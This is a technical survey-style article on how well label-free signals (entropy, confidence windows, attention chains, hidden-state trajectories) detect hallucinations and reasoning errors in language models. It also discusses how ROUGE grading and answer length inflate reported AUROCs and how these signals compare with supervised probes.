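Each bar means an average over pairs of tokens. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the prompt, 0.7 within the answer and 0.5 between the two, the distance is 0.3. If the similarity between the two rises to 0.65, the distance falls to 0. To compare texts of different lengths, the method estimates how often a distance this large would arise by chance if the prompt and answer tokens came from the same distribution.

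It computes this for at most six attention heads, using each head's output vectors, and averages the results. It uses labels to choose the heads. The standard version picks those that best separate marked hallucinations from supported answers. The version that Oblovatny and colleagues call unsupervised picks them using SNLI, so it needs no marked hallucinations. But SNLI's labels show whether one sentence follows from another, and judging that is almost the same task as checking an answer against a document.

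On Mistral-7B, the standard version of the distance had an AUROC of 0.69 on RAGTruth questions, 0.60 on RAGTruth summaries and 0.93 on SQuAD. Maximum output entropy, which needs no choice of heads, scored 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75. The distance was better than entropy on SQuAD but almost no better on the longer texts in RAGTruth. This may be because a summary can copy most of its wording from an article and change a single name, which would barely move the cloud.

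### Learning from the model's own checks

Srey and colleagues' method, IRIS, prompts a model to reason step by step about whether a statement is true and then state its confidence as a number, which serves as a pseudo-label. A small neural network learns to predict this pseudo-label from the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning. Because some pseudo-labels are wrong, the training target is a weighted average of the pseudo-label and the network's current prediction. For example, if the pseudo-label is 0.9 and has a weight of 0.8, and the network predicts 0.3, the target is 0.78.

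They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check three collections: True-False, which contains simple factual statements; HaluEval2, which contains ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions; and HELM. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Method | True-False | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 52.4 | 50.7 | 54.1 |
| CCS | 63.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| Best other unsupervised method | 87.5 | 66.0 | 62.1 |
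| IRIS | 90.4 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Same network trained on real labels | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

Srey and colleagues report relative improvements of 3.2%, 7.0% and 10.2% over the best other unsupervised method, which correspond to 2.8, 4.6 and 6.3 percentage points. On True-False and HELM, the best other method was asking the model to reason and give a verdict. The comparison is slightly uneven because the results for trained networks come from a held-out fifth of each dataset, while those for prompting seem to cover the whole dataset.

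### What if the model's judgement is wrong?

The networks in the last two rows of the table use the same hidden states and differ only in their training labels, so comparing them shows the effect of real labels. On True-False, where the model's own verdicts were usually right, real labels improved accuracy by less than one point. On HELM, where the verdicts were often wrong, they improved it by more than nine. The biomedical part of HaluEval2 is a clearer case. Asking the model directly and using IRIS both gave 60% accuracy, while the network with real labels reached 73%. The hidden states contained useful information about which answers were right, but the model's own judgements weren't good enough to train a network to find it.

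The kind of mistake also matters. Suppose the model labels one false statement in five as true. A network with enough examples can largely average out these mistakes if they are random, but if they are all popular myths, it may learn to classify myths as true. Mixing the pseudo-labels with the network's predictions doesn't solve this, because those predictions will contain the same mistake.

MIND is less exposed to this problem because its labels come from Wikipedia. If a model continues an article with "Sydney" where the original has "Canberra", MIND labels the continuation false however confident the model is. HaloScope would probably label a myth true if the myth's hidden state resembled those of correct answers. CCS doesn't use the model's own answers, so it could find the truth when they are wrong, but only if truth is the most prominent contrast in the hidden states. Canavan and colleagues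 warn that without labels such failures can go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

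## Do the signals find errors inside long reasoning?

Several label-free signals help choose among complete reasoning traces. They typically add a few percentage points of accuracy over a majority vote, or match its accuracy with about half the text. But none of the tests described here shows that such a signal can locate the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

### What changes when the answer comes last

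Models trained to reason can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an average over so many tokens can hide a bad step. Suppose a model's tokens have a mean log-probability of −0.2, except for one 50-token step with a mean of −2. That step lowers the overall average to −1.1 in a 100-token text, but only to −0.209 in a 10,000-token trace.

Judging a solution by its most uncertain point instead of its average uncertainty helps only sometimes. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) compared several summaries of output entropy on solutions by three models. For all three, the highest entropy in a solution detected wrong answers better than the average on MATH (AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.81, against 0.73 to 0.77) but worse on GSM8K.

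Later steps also build on earlier errors. If a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and then adds 6, the answer 60 follows from what it has written, and the model may give 60 a probability close to 1. Any sign of uncertainty is likely to appear at the multiplication rather than at the answer.

A reasoning trace can reach the correct final answer despite containing a wrong step, either because the model later fixes the step or because a second error cancels it. Almost all the tests in this area grade only the final answer.

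### The least confident stretch

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, try to avoid the dilution by measuring confidence locally. Their method, DeepConf, gives each position i a confidence based on the k most likely tokens there, whichever one the model picks:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

The score is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens' probabilities have large negative logarithms. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

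DeepConf averages these values over overlapping windows of up to 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can be its lowest window, the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or its tail confidence, which is the average over the last 2,048 tokens. None of these needs labels. To answer a question, the model writes 512 traces, and DeepConf keeps the most confident 10% and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition mathematics, first for a plain majority vote and then for tail confidence:

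| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7, 93.3 | 82.3, 87.4 | 93.2, 93.3 | 69.6, 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3, 89.4 | 80.1, 80.2 | 93.3, 91.2 | 63.3, 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7, 97.4 | 97.0, 99.9 | 86.7, 89.4 | 92.9, 88.9 |

The gain is large for DeepSeek-8B but averages only about half a point for the other two models. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

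It is also unclear how much the windows contribute, because in the main results the local measures both filter traces and weight votes, while average confidence over the whole trace only weights votes. When the filter keeps 90% of traces, the local measures usually do about as well as a plain vote. However, Fu and colleagues show that, on HMMT 2025, tail confidence and the lowest windows separate right from wrong traces better than the average does.

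They attribute the losses to models that are overconfident on wrong answers, and suggest keeping 90% of traces as the safer choice.

DeepConf can also stop traces early. The model first completes 16 traces to set a confidence threshold for the question, and the method then abandons any later trace when confidence in its current window falls below that threshold. Sampling ends once one answer holds 95% of the vote weight. With the strict 10% setting, the method used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than 512 full traces, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. Part of the saving comes from the agreement rule rather than from abandoning weak traces.

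### Learning from the whole confidence curve

*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) tests whether the sequence of confidences alone can reveal a correct trace. Its detector, NeuralConf, is a small neural network that takes only the last 2,048 DeepConf confidences as input, without the question, the words or the hidden states. NeuralConf is a labelled readout because it is trained on traces marked by whether their final answers match the reference, with 600 training questions per dataset and 128 traces per question. Right and wrong traces form clearer groups in its internal representation than in the raw confidences, but it learned that representation from the labels.

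With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, weighting votes by NeuralConf raised accuracy over a majority vote from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each test had 300 questions, so the gain was about one question on MATH and two on each of the others. DeepConf's tail confidence with the 10% filter did worse than the majority vote on all three, scoring 74.7% on MMLU. Liu and colleagues point out that the filter left about 13 traces in the vote, compared with 51 in the original tests.

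Confidences near the end of a trace were the most informative, so the confidence curve may show whether the model has settled on an answer more than whether it made a mistake on the way. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, neither NeuralConf nor tail confidence did much better than chance with the 1.5B model, but both worked better with a 7B model.

### When wrong traces are the confident ones

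In *THINKROUTER*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a pattern that seems to contradict DeepConf. They studied Soft Thinking, in which the model passes a weighted blend of the most likely tokens' vectors to the next reasoning step instead of choosing one token. They counted a step as low-confidence if the most likely token's probability was below a cut-off. For Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on science questions and coding tasks, traces that ended in a wrong answer usually had a smaller share of low-confidence steps than traces that ended in a right one.

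Xu and colleagues suspect that blending incompatible continuations adds noise that makes the model confident without good reason. Their method therefore writes an ordinary token when confidence is low and blends tokens otherwise. It uses ten examples from each dataset to choose the confidence cut-off. For Qwen3-1.7B, the method raised average accuracy on science and mathematics by 19.7 points over ordinary written reasoning. This gain shows that switching between the two modes helps, but not that confidence can identify a wrong trace.

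Something similar can happen in ordinary written reasoning. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used the average negative log-probability of GPT-OSS-20B's tokens to flag errors, and found AUROCs of 0.41 on MATH and 0.33 on GSM8K. Both are below chance, so wrong solutions tended to have more probable tokens than right ones. Average output entropy scored 0.77 and 0.74 on the same solutions, although one would expect the two measures to behave similarly.

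Low confidence may have more than one cause. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers disagree on whether high-entropy tokens mark real choices between lines of reasoning or just the model's uncertainty. Fu and colleagues associate low confidence with words such as "wait" and "however", which they see as disrupting the reasoning. But a model also writes "wait" just before it corrects a mistake.

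### Following attention back from the answer

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (UQAC), look for the few tokens in a trace that the answer depends on. UQAC starts from the answer's tokens and, for each, uses the 16 heads whose attention is least spread out. It ignores the first token of the prompt, a common attention sink, and gives less weight to the ten most recent tokens. It then picks up to three earlier tokens with the highest combined attention and repeats the search from those until it finds nothing new in the reasoning. From this chain, it keeps at most ten tokens, those most similar to the answer in the last layer.

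The score requires no labels. One version multiplies the probability of the answer, given the reasoning, by the probability of the chain. If the answer has probability 0.99 and two chain tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.71. The full version also counts other ways of reaching the same answer. Suppose the second chain token had an alternative with probability 0.2, and the answer would have probability 0.05 after that alternative. This adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.009, for a total of 0.72.

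These are the mean AUROCs over nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. BBH is a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, given the reasoning | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| UQAC, full version | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

UQAC is at best negligibly better than the answer's own probability on GSM8K and BBH, and it is worse on MATH. The probability of the whole response does best on the two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, which Li and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions being longer. When they chose tokens by similarity alone, without attention, the average AUROC for three small models fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

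UQAC's main reported advantage is calibration. Its confidence differed from accuracy by 0.24 to 0.34 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for the probability of the whole response. However, the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have produced a calibration error of 0.

### Hidden states over time

*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) measures how hidden states change over the course of a reasoning trace, whereas Chain-of-Embedding measures how they change across layers. It splits the trace into segments of 500 tokens and averages the hidden states in each segment, separately for every layer. It then computes three signals from these averages. Net change is the distance between the first and last averages, divided by the number of segments. Cumulative change is the sum of the distances between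 neighbouring averages. Aligned change is the average cosine similarity between each step from one average to the next and the overall change from first to last.

Here are two paths of four segments in two dimensions:

| Path | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) | 0.56 | 3 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) | 0.25 | 3 | 0.33 |

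A path through a model's internal states that doubles back can have the same cumulative change as a direct path but less net change. Vilas and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher net and aligned change and lower cumulative change. On three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters, tested on science, competition mathematics and route planning, these signals had mean AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74. Two measures adapted from Chain-of-Embedding, the size and angle of the change between layers, scored 0.58 and 0.67. Output entropy at the start of the final answer scored 0.44, which is consistent with the idea that this late signal contains little information about earlier mistakes.

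All three signals depend on the length of the trace. If every move has size 1 and goes in a new, unrelated direction, aligned change is 0.58 after three moves and 0.26 after fifteen. Net change also falls and cumulative change rises, so a longer trace looks worse on every signal.

Vilas and colleagues use the signals by sampling traces one at a time and accepting the first whose score passes a threshold. If none of five passes, they take a majority vote. This was 2.6 points more accurate on average than always voting over five traces, and it used 48% fewer tokens. Choosing the shortest of the five lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so length alone can't explain the result. But they set the thresholds using traces marked right or wrong, and the main comparison doesn't include always accepting the first trace, which would save even more tokens.

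The signals also become informative before the trace is complete, with AUROCs above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. In another test, a classifier trained on labelled traces used the signals after 2,000 tokens to choose which of five traces to finish. This took 61% fewer tokens than completing all five, and accuracy was about two points higher than with a majority vote.

### Tokens that settle late

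In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure how late in the layers a model settles on each token. They apply the model's output step to the hidden state at every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. A token settles at the first layer where this prediction comes close to the final one (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.5). It counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers, from layer 31 in a 36-layer model. The score is the share of deep-thinking tokens in the trace, and a high share is meant to indicate a right answer.

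To test the score, they sorted traces into five groups by score and correlated the groups' scores with their accuracies. The correlation averaged 0.69 over eight model settings and four datasets, compared with 0.61 for the best confidence measure and 0.59 for preferring shorter traces. These correlations are a poor measure of how well the score separates correct traces from incorrect ones. If the five groups had accuracies of 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, and their scores were evenly spaced, the correlation would be 1, but using a trace's group to predict whether it is correct would give an AUROC of only 0.52.

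A more practical test sampled 48 traces per question, scored each on its first 50 tokens, and finished only the better-scoring half. A majority vote over these used about half as many tokens as a vote over all 48. For GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7% on AIME 2025 and stayed at 80.0% on HMMT 2025. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it rose from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2025 and from 63.3% to 66.7% on HMMT 2025. The baseline is somewhat uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports 90.0% for GPT-OSS-120B's plain vote on AIME 2025. The results also don't include a vote over a random half of the traces, which would save as many tokens and might lose little accuracy.

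Using more of the trace didn't help. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 94.7% with the first 50 tokens, 92.0% with the first 100 and 94.0% with the whole trace. A complete trace averaged about 6,400 tokens, so a score based on the first 50 can't detect errors the model makes later. It may reflect whether the model started with a promising approach.

### Predicting success and filtering drafts

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes to predict whether step-by-step reasoning would succeed. For each of two models on each of three sets of mathematics problems, they used 10,000 labelled examples, split equally between right and wrong answers. Before the model wrote anything, the probes were right 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 54% to 69% for a classifier that used only the text.

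If the probes detected errors in the reasoning, they should have improved as the model wrote more. On multiple-choice algebra with Mistral 7B, the probe's accuracy rose from 65% before the first token to 80% at the end. On olympiad problems with Llama 3.1 8B, it was 76% at both points, so the probe was probably judging the difficulty of the problem. The 512-token limit may have made it easier to predict correctness this way, because solutions to the olympiad problems averaged 402 tokens and many may have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

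*Look Before You Leap* (Kingetsu, Yokoo and colleagues, 2026) uses Chain-of-Embedding to check text as the model drafts it. The model writes four ten-token continuations, and the method scores every cut-off point in each. The method then accepts the longest stretch that scores above a threshold, which it sets from 50 unlabelled prompts.

When the score was used to steer Qwen3-8B-Thinking over short stretches of reasoning, accuracy on 100 problems from each dataset was 98% on GSM8K, 92% on MATH and 61% on GPQA. A majority vote over four traces reached 97.2%, 91.5% and 58.3%, and took 2.6 to 7.9 times as long. On AIME, the vote was more accurate. When Kingetsu and colleagues used the score to choose among four finished traces, they did worse than with a single trace in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The score may therefore be more useful for steering a model over short stretches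 than for judging its finished reasoning. On MATH, replacing the score with log-probability lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points.

### Finding the wrong step

Testing whether a signal locates errors requires traces in which someone has marked the first wrong step, and a count of how often the signal picks out that step. None of the label-free methods described here has passed such a test. DeepConf's lowest-confidence window can span 2,048 tokens, enough for dozens of steps. UQAC picks out individual tokens, but Li and colleagues check only whether the final answer is right. Kingetsu and colleagues' method rejects specific fragments, but they report only a weak link between acceptance and correct answers and do not count the errors in the rejected text.

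*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) comes closer to answering this question by comparing attention entropy with the accuracy of individual steps. It averages the entropy over the heads in each layer as the model writes. Even a strong correlation would not show that the measure can find the mistake in a particular trace, because entropy and errors could both increase as the trace gets longer.

*Where CoT Reasoning Commits* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual attention heads through the reasoning. It calculates entropy from how evenly a head supports the possible answers, not from how widely the head spreads its attention. "Steadfast" heads consistently favour one answer, while "wavering" heads have no lasting favourite. Training just 30 wavering heads recovered over 98% of the performance of training the whole model, and training steadfast heads helped much less. Wavering heads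 are therefore promising targets for further training, but their entropy doesn't indicate which step of a given trace is wrong.

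## How much of the measured accuracy comes from answer length and faulty grading?

An AUROC compares a score with labels, so errors in the labels can distort it. In question answering, the labels have often come from ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are correct, which makes any signal that rises with length look accurate. When researchers regraded one model's answers with a better method, EigenScore lost about half its advantage over guessing.

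### Why word overlap penalises long answers

The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If this sequence makes up a share P of the answer's words and a share R of the reference's words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". One of the answer's twelve words matches, so P is 1/12, R is 1 and the score is 0.15. Researchers typically count an answer as correct above a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5, so this one counts as wrong, while "1813" alone would score 1. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so at a cut-off of 0.3 every answer of six or more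 words fails. Wrong answers can also pass. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

Suppose a detector uses only length and scores shorter answers as more likely to be correct. It is tested on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, with 25 long and 25 short answers in each group. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones perfectly, it accepts 25 short answers and rejects 50 long and 25 short ones. Measured against these labels, the detector's AUROC is 0.83.

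Random grading errors do less damage. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a grader flips each label with probability p, the measured AUROC is (1 − 2p) times the true one, plus p. With 10% errors, a true 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the better signal still scores higher. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is no longer guaranteed when the grader's errors and the signal depend on the same thing, such as answer length. The errors then favour some signals over others, and a larger test set doesn't remove this bias.

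### Regrading the same answers

*The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on three question sets: NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without its passages. It graded each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compare the answer with the reference answer.

To check the graders, three people judged each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE had marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the model judge. Each grader marked 96% of the wrong answers as wrong. The sample deliberately included cases where the two graders disagreed, so the 40% is not a general rate. It must also have included cases where they agreed, because otherwise exactly one grader would have marked each wrong answer as wrong, and the two graders' rates would add up to 100%.

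On the full NQ-Open question set, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while the model judge accepted 39.0%. ROUGE must therefore have rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted.

On these Mistral answers, EigenScore's AUROC fell from 0.873 under ROUGE to 0.669 under the judge, and perplexity's fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper advertises the second change as a drop of 45.9%, but that figure divides the loss by the lower AUROC. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. These are the mean AUROCs over the three question sets:

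| Signal | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length predicts correctness better than every other signal in the table on both models when answers are graded with ROUGE, but worse than semantic entropy and EigenScore when they are graded by the judge. On Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy improved slightly after regrading, so faulty labels don't inflate the measured accuracy of every signal.

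The effect is smaller when the prompt includes five example questions with brief answers, which encourage the model to answer briefly. With these examples, EigenScore's mean falls only from 0.76 to 0.75 on Llama and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Mistral. The original EigenScore tests used mostly short answers, so ROUGE probably inflated those results less than it inflated Mistral's.

The regraded results may also be flawed, because the paper seems to report whichever direction of a signal works better in each case. None of the more than 200 AUROCs in its full results is below 0.5, although a dozen are within 0.02 of it, and signals that weak should fall below 0.5 about half the time. The direction may well have been reversed for perplexity on Mistral. Longer answers tended to have lower perplexity there, so high perplexity would point to the short answers that ROUGE accepts. If so, the 0.852 comes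 from treating low perplexity as the sign of error, when high perplexity is usually the sign.

### Length as a detector

Length still separates right from wrong answers to some extent when the model judge supplies the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* compared three length measures with other signals, using the prompts that contain examples:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
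| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On each model, a different length measure does slightly better than EigenScore, and choosing between them requires labels. Semantic entropy does better than EigenScore and the length measures on both models. EigenScore is also strongly correlated with length, at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Comparing hidden states across ten samples may therefore give a user little more information than a word count would.

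Refusals could explain part of the link between length and error. The judge labels "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. Refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations on each set. A refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer, so a length measure could gain accuracy just by detecting refusals, which users can see for themselves.

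Studies disagree about how well answer length predicts correctness under fair grading. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models, using the same three question sets plus SimpleQA. Length was competitive when they graded by word overlap but came last when they used model judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged the verdicts of several judges and found that answer length ranked among the top three of 14 signals in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% for EigenScore. When they instead chose the grader that gave each signal its best results, answer length ranked in the top three in 56% of cases, and perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44%.

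The usefulness of length also depends on the task. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier using only response length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised it only to 0.858. But on narrow questions with short responses, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers about company filings, in which the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. A detector could do well on such pairs just by measuring length.

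### When longer answers really are worse

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 signals on Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. One of their four datasets was RAGTruth, in which people marked every phrase that the supplied text did not support. These labels were not based on ROUGE, but response length still predicted them. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with an unsupported phrase rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

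Much of this increase could arise because a response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported phrase. If every sentence, in short and long responses alike, independently had a 10% chance of containing one, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would count as hallucinated.

These are the mean AUROCs over the three models. Apart from RAGTruth, the tasks were short factual questions, long encyclopedia-style answers, and questions about invented things, where the right response is to say that the thing doesn't seem to exist:

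| Signal | RAGTruth | Short questions | Long answers | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention Score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| RAUQ | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The Attention Score's results are within 0.03 of the token count's on every task, probably because the study used LM-Polygraph's version of the score, which gets more extreme as answers get longer. Length didn't help predict correctness on the long answers, where the models often reached the length limit. More than 99% of Llama 2 13B's valid answers there stopped at exactly 256 tokens.

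To control for length, Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into fifths by length and measured the AUROC within each fifth. Token count then had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. The probability of the whole answer kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 in every fifth on Mistral, so length can't account for its success there. On both Llama models, its AUROC fell to about chance or below. The Attention Score's AUROC on Llama 2 13B rose from 0.50 among the shortest responses to 0.77 among the longest, which suggests that it measures something besides length, at least in long responses. EigenScore, RAUQ and perplexity had AUROCs below 0.5 on RAGTruth even before any adjustment for length.

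### Checks to look for in a published result

Readers can better judge a reported AUROC when it comes with a length baseline, human-checked labels, and a clear account of how refusals were handled, and when the direction and layer were chosen before the test.

A length baseline should use the same answers and labels as the detector. Even better checks are to compare answers of similar length and to measure how much a score depends on length after accounting for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) ran the second check on a confidence score based on an answer's first token. With a Llama model, the score's correlation with length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA. Comparing false alarms on short and long answers is also useful. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) found that its own score raised more of them on the longest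 answers. To correct for length, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) fits a straight line that predicts a score from length, then keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This needs no labels, but it discards useful information wherever longer answers really do contain more errors. Other surface features can also mislead, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat an AUROC above 0.85 with suspicion if it is less than 0.05 higher than that of a detector that sees only the text.

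Model judges are better than word overlap, but they still need checking. Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers and found that model judges agreed with them best, but they still recommend a new human check for each new task. Averaging across judges reduces random variation, and Ielanskyi and colleagues report that using four judges roughly halves the uncertainty in a measured AUROC. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced a Llama judge with a Qwen one, the ranking of the signals barely changed, even though the two judges agreed on only 72% of Mistral's long answers. That stable ranking is reassuring only if the judges don't share a bias. Mathematics problems and code with tests largely avoid the issue because a program can check the result.

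Papers treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as errors, while the test with invented things counts them as correct. A signal that only detects refusals would therefore have to be read in opposite directions on the two. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts refusals and false answers under one label but reports how common refusals are, so a reader can judge their influence. When refusals are left out, the number of excluded answers can depend on the judge. On the short questions, the Llama judge's labels excluded 233 of Llama 2 7B's 2,000 answers as refusals or unverifiable, and the Qwen judge's labels excluded 511.

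Researchers often learn only after testing whether a higher score indicates a correct or an incorrect answer. In *HalluScan* (2026), three of six detectors gave correct responses slightly higher error scores than hallucinated ones, and the paper discloses that it reversed all three before reporting its main results. A layer chosen on one subject may also fail on another, since Yeats and colleagues found that layers 30 and 31 worked best for multiplication, but layers 14 to 16 worked best for historical dates and counting. Hajji and colleagues tried nine values of α for RAUQ and their own variants and kept the one with the highest AUROC on their benchmarks, which probably inflates the reported results somewhat.

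## How far do label-free signals fall short of supervised probes?

A supervised probe trained on labelled answers from the same dataset usually separates right answers from wrong ones much better than a label-free signal does. Estimates of its advantage in AUROC range from 0.02 to about 0.3, partly because the tests differ so much. The advantage can disappear when the probe is trained on labels from another dataset or kind of task.

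### A probe trained on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced the best-known supervised probe, SAPLMA, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes the hidden state of a statement's last token at one layer and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Many later papers use logistic regression instead.

The logistic regression has the same form as the probe in Contrast-Consistent Search, but training compares its output p with a label. The loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. If p is 0.9 for a true statement, the loss is 0.11. A probe pointing the opposite way would give the same statement a p of 0.1 and a loss of 2.30, so the labels determine which end of the direction means "true".

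Azaria and Mitchell built 6,084 statements on six topics and always tested the probe on a topic left out of training, to check that it had learned more than a topic's vocabulary. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a fact from another row of a table, such as the atomic number of a different element. With LLaMA-2-7B at its best layer, the probe's accuracy averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, it averaged 71%. Prompting OPT to classify the statements, with a few labelled examples, gave 54%.

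The models did not write these statements themselves. On 245 sentences that OPT did write, SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer, and its accuracy was only 56% to 64%. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. Resetting the threshold with labels for 30% of the sentences raised accuracy to between 65% and 71%. The best layer was 28, compared with 20 on the original statements, so choosing the layer on those statements would have lowered AUROC by about 0.04.

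### Twenty-two methods compared

Most label-free methods that use hidden states are newer than SAPLMA. In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 methods, including several of these label-free ones, on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B. On eleven other models, they ran only SAPLMA, their own probe DRIFT, a variant of DRIFT, and SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT is a label-free method that looks for contradictions between ten sampled answers.

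Some datasets may make detection look easy. HaluEval, for example, pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT wrote, and the prompt contains the text of both. A control that compared the answers by their words alone, giving rare words more weight, had an AUROC of 0.98 without running the model. DRIFT, which trains a logistic regression on the changes in hidden states between four layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62.

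These are the AUROCs of selected methods on Llama 3.3 70B. HalluShift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states 60% and 85% of the way up the network.

| Method | Trained on labels | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | Yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
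| Asking the model | No | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| MIND | No | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
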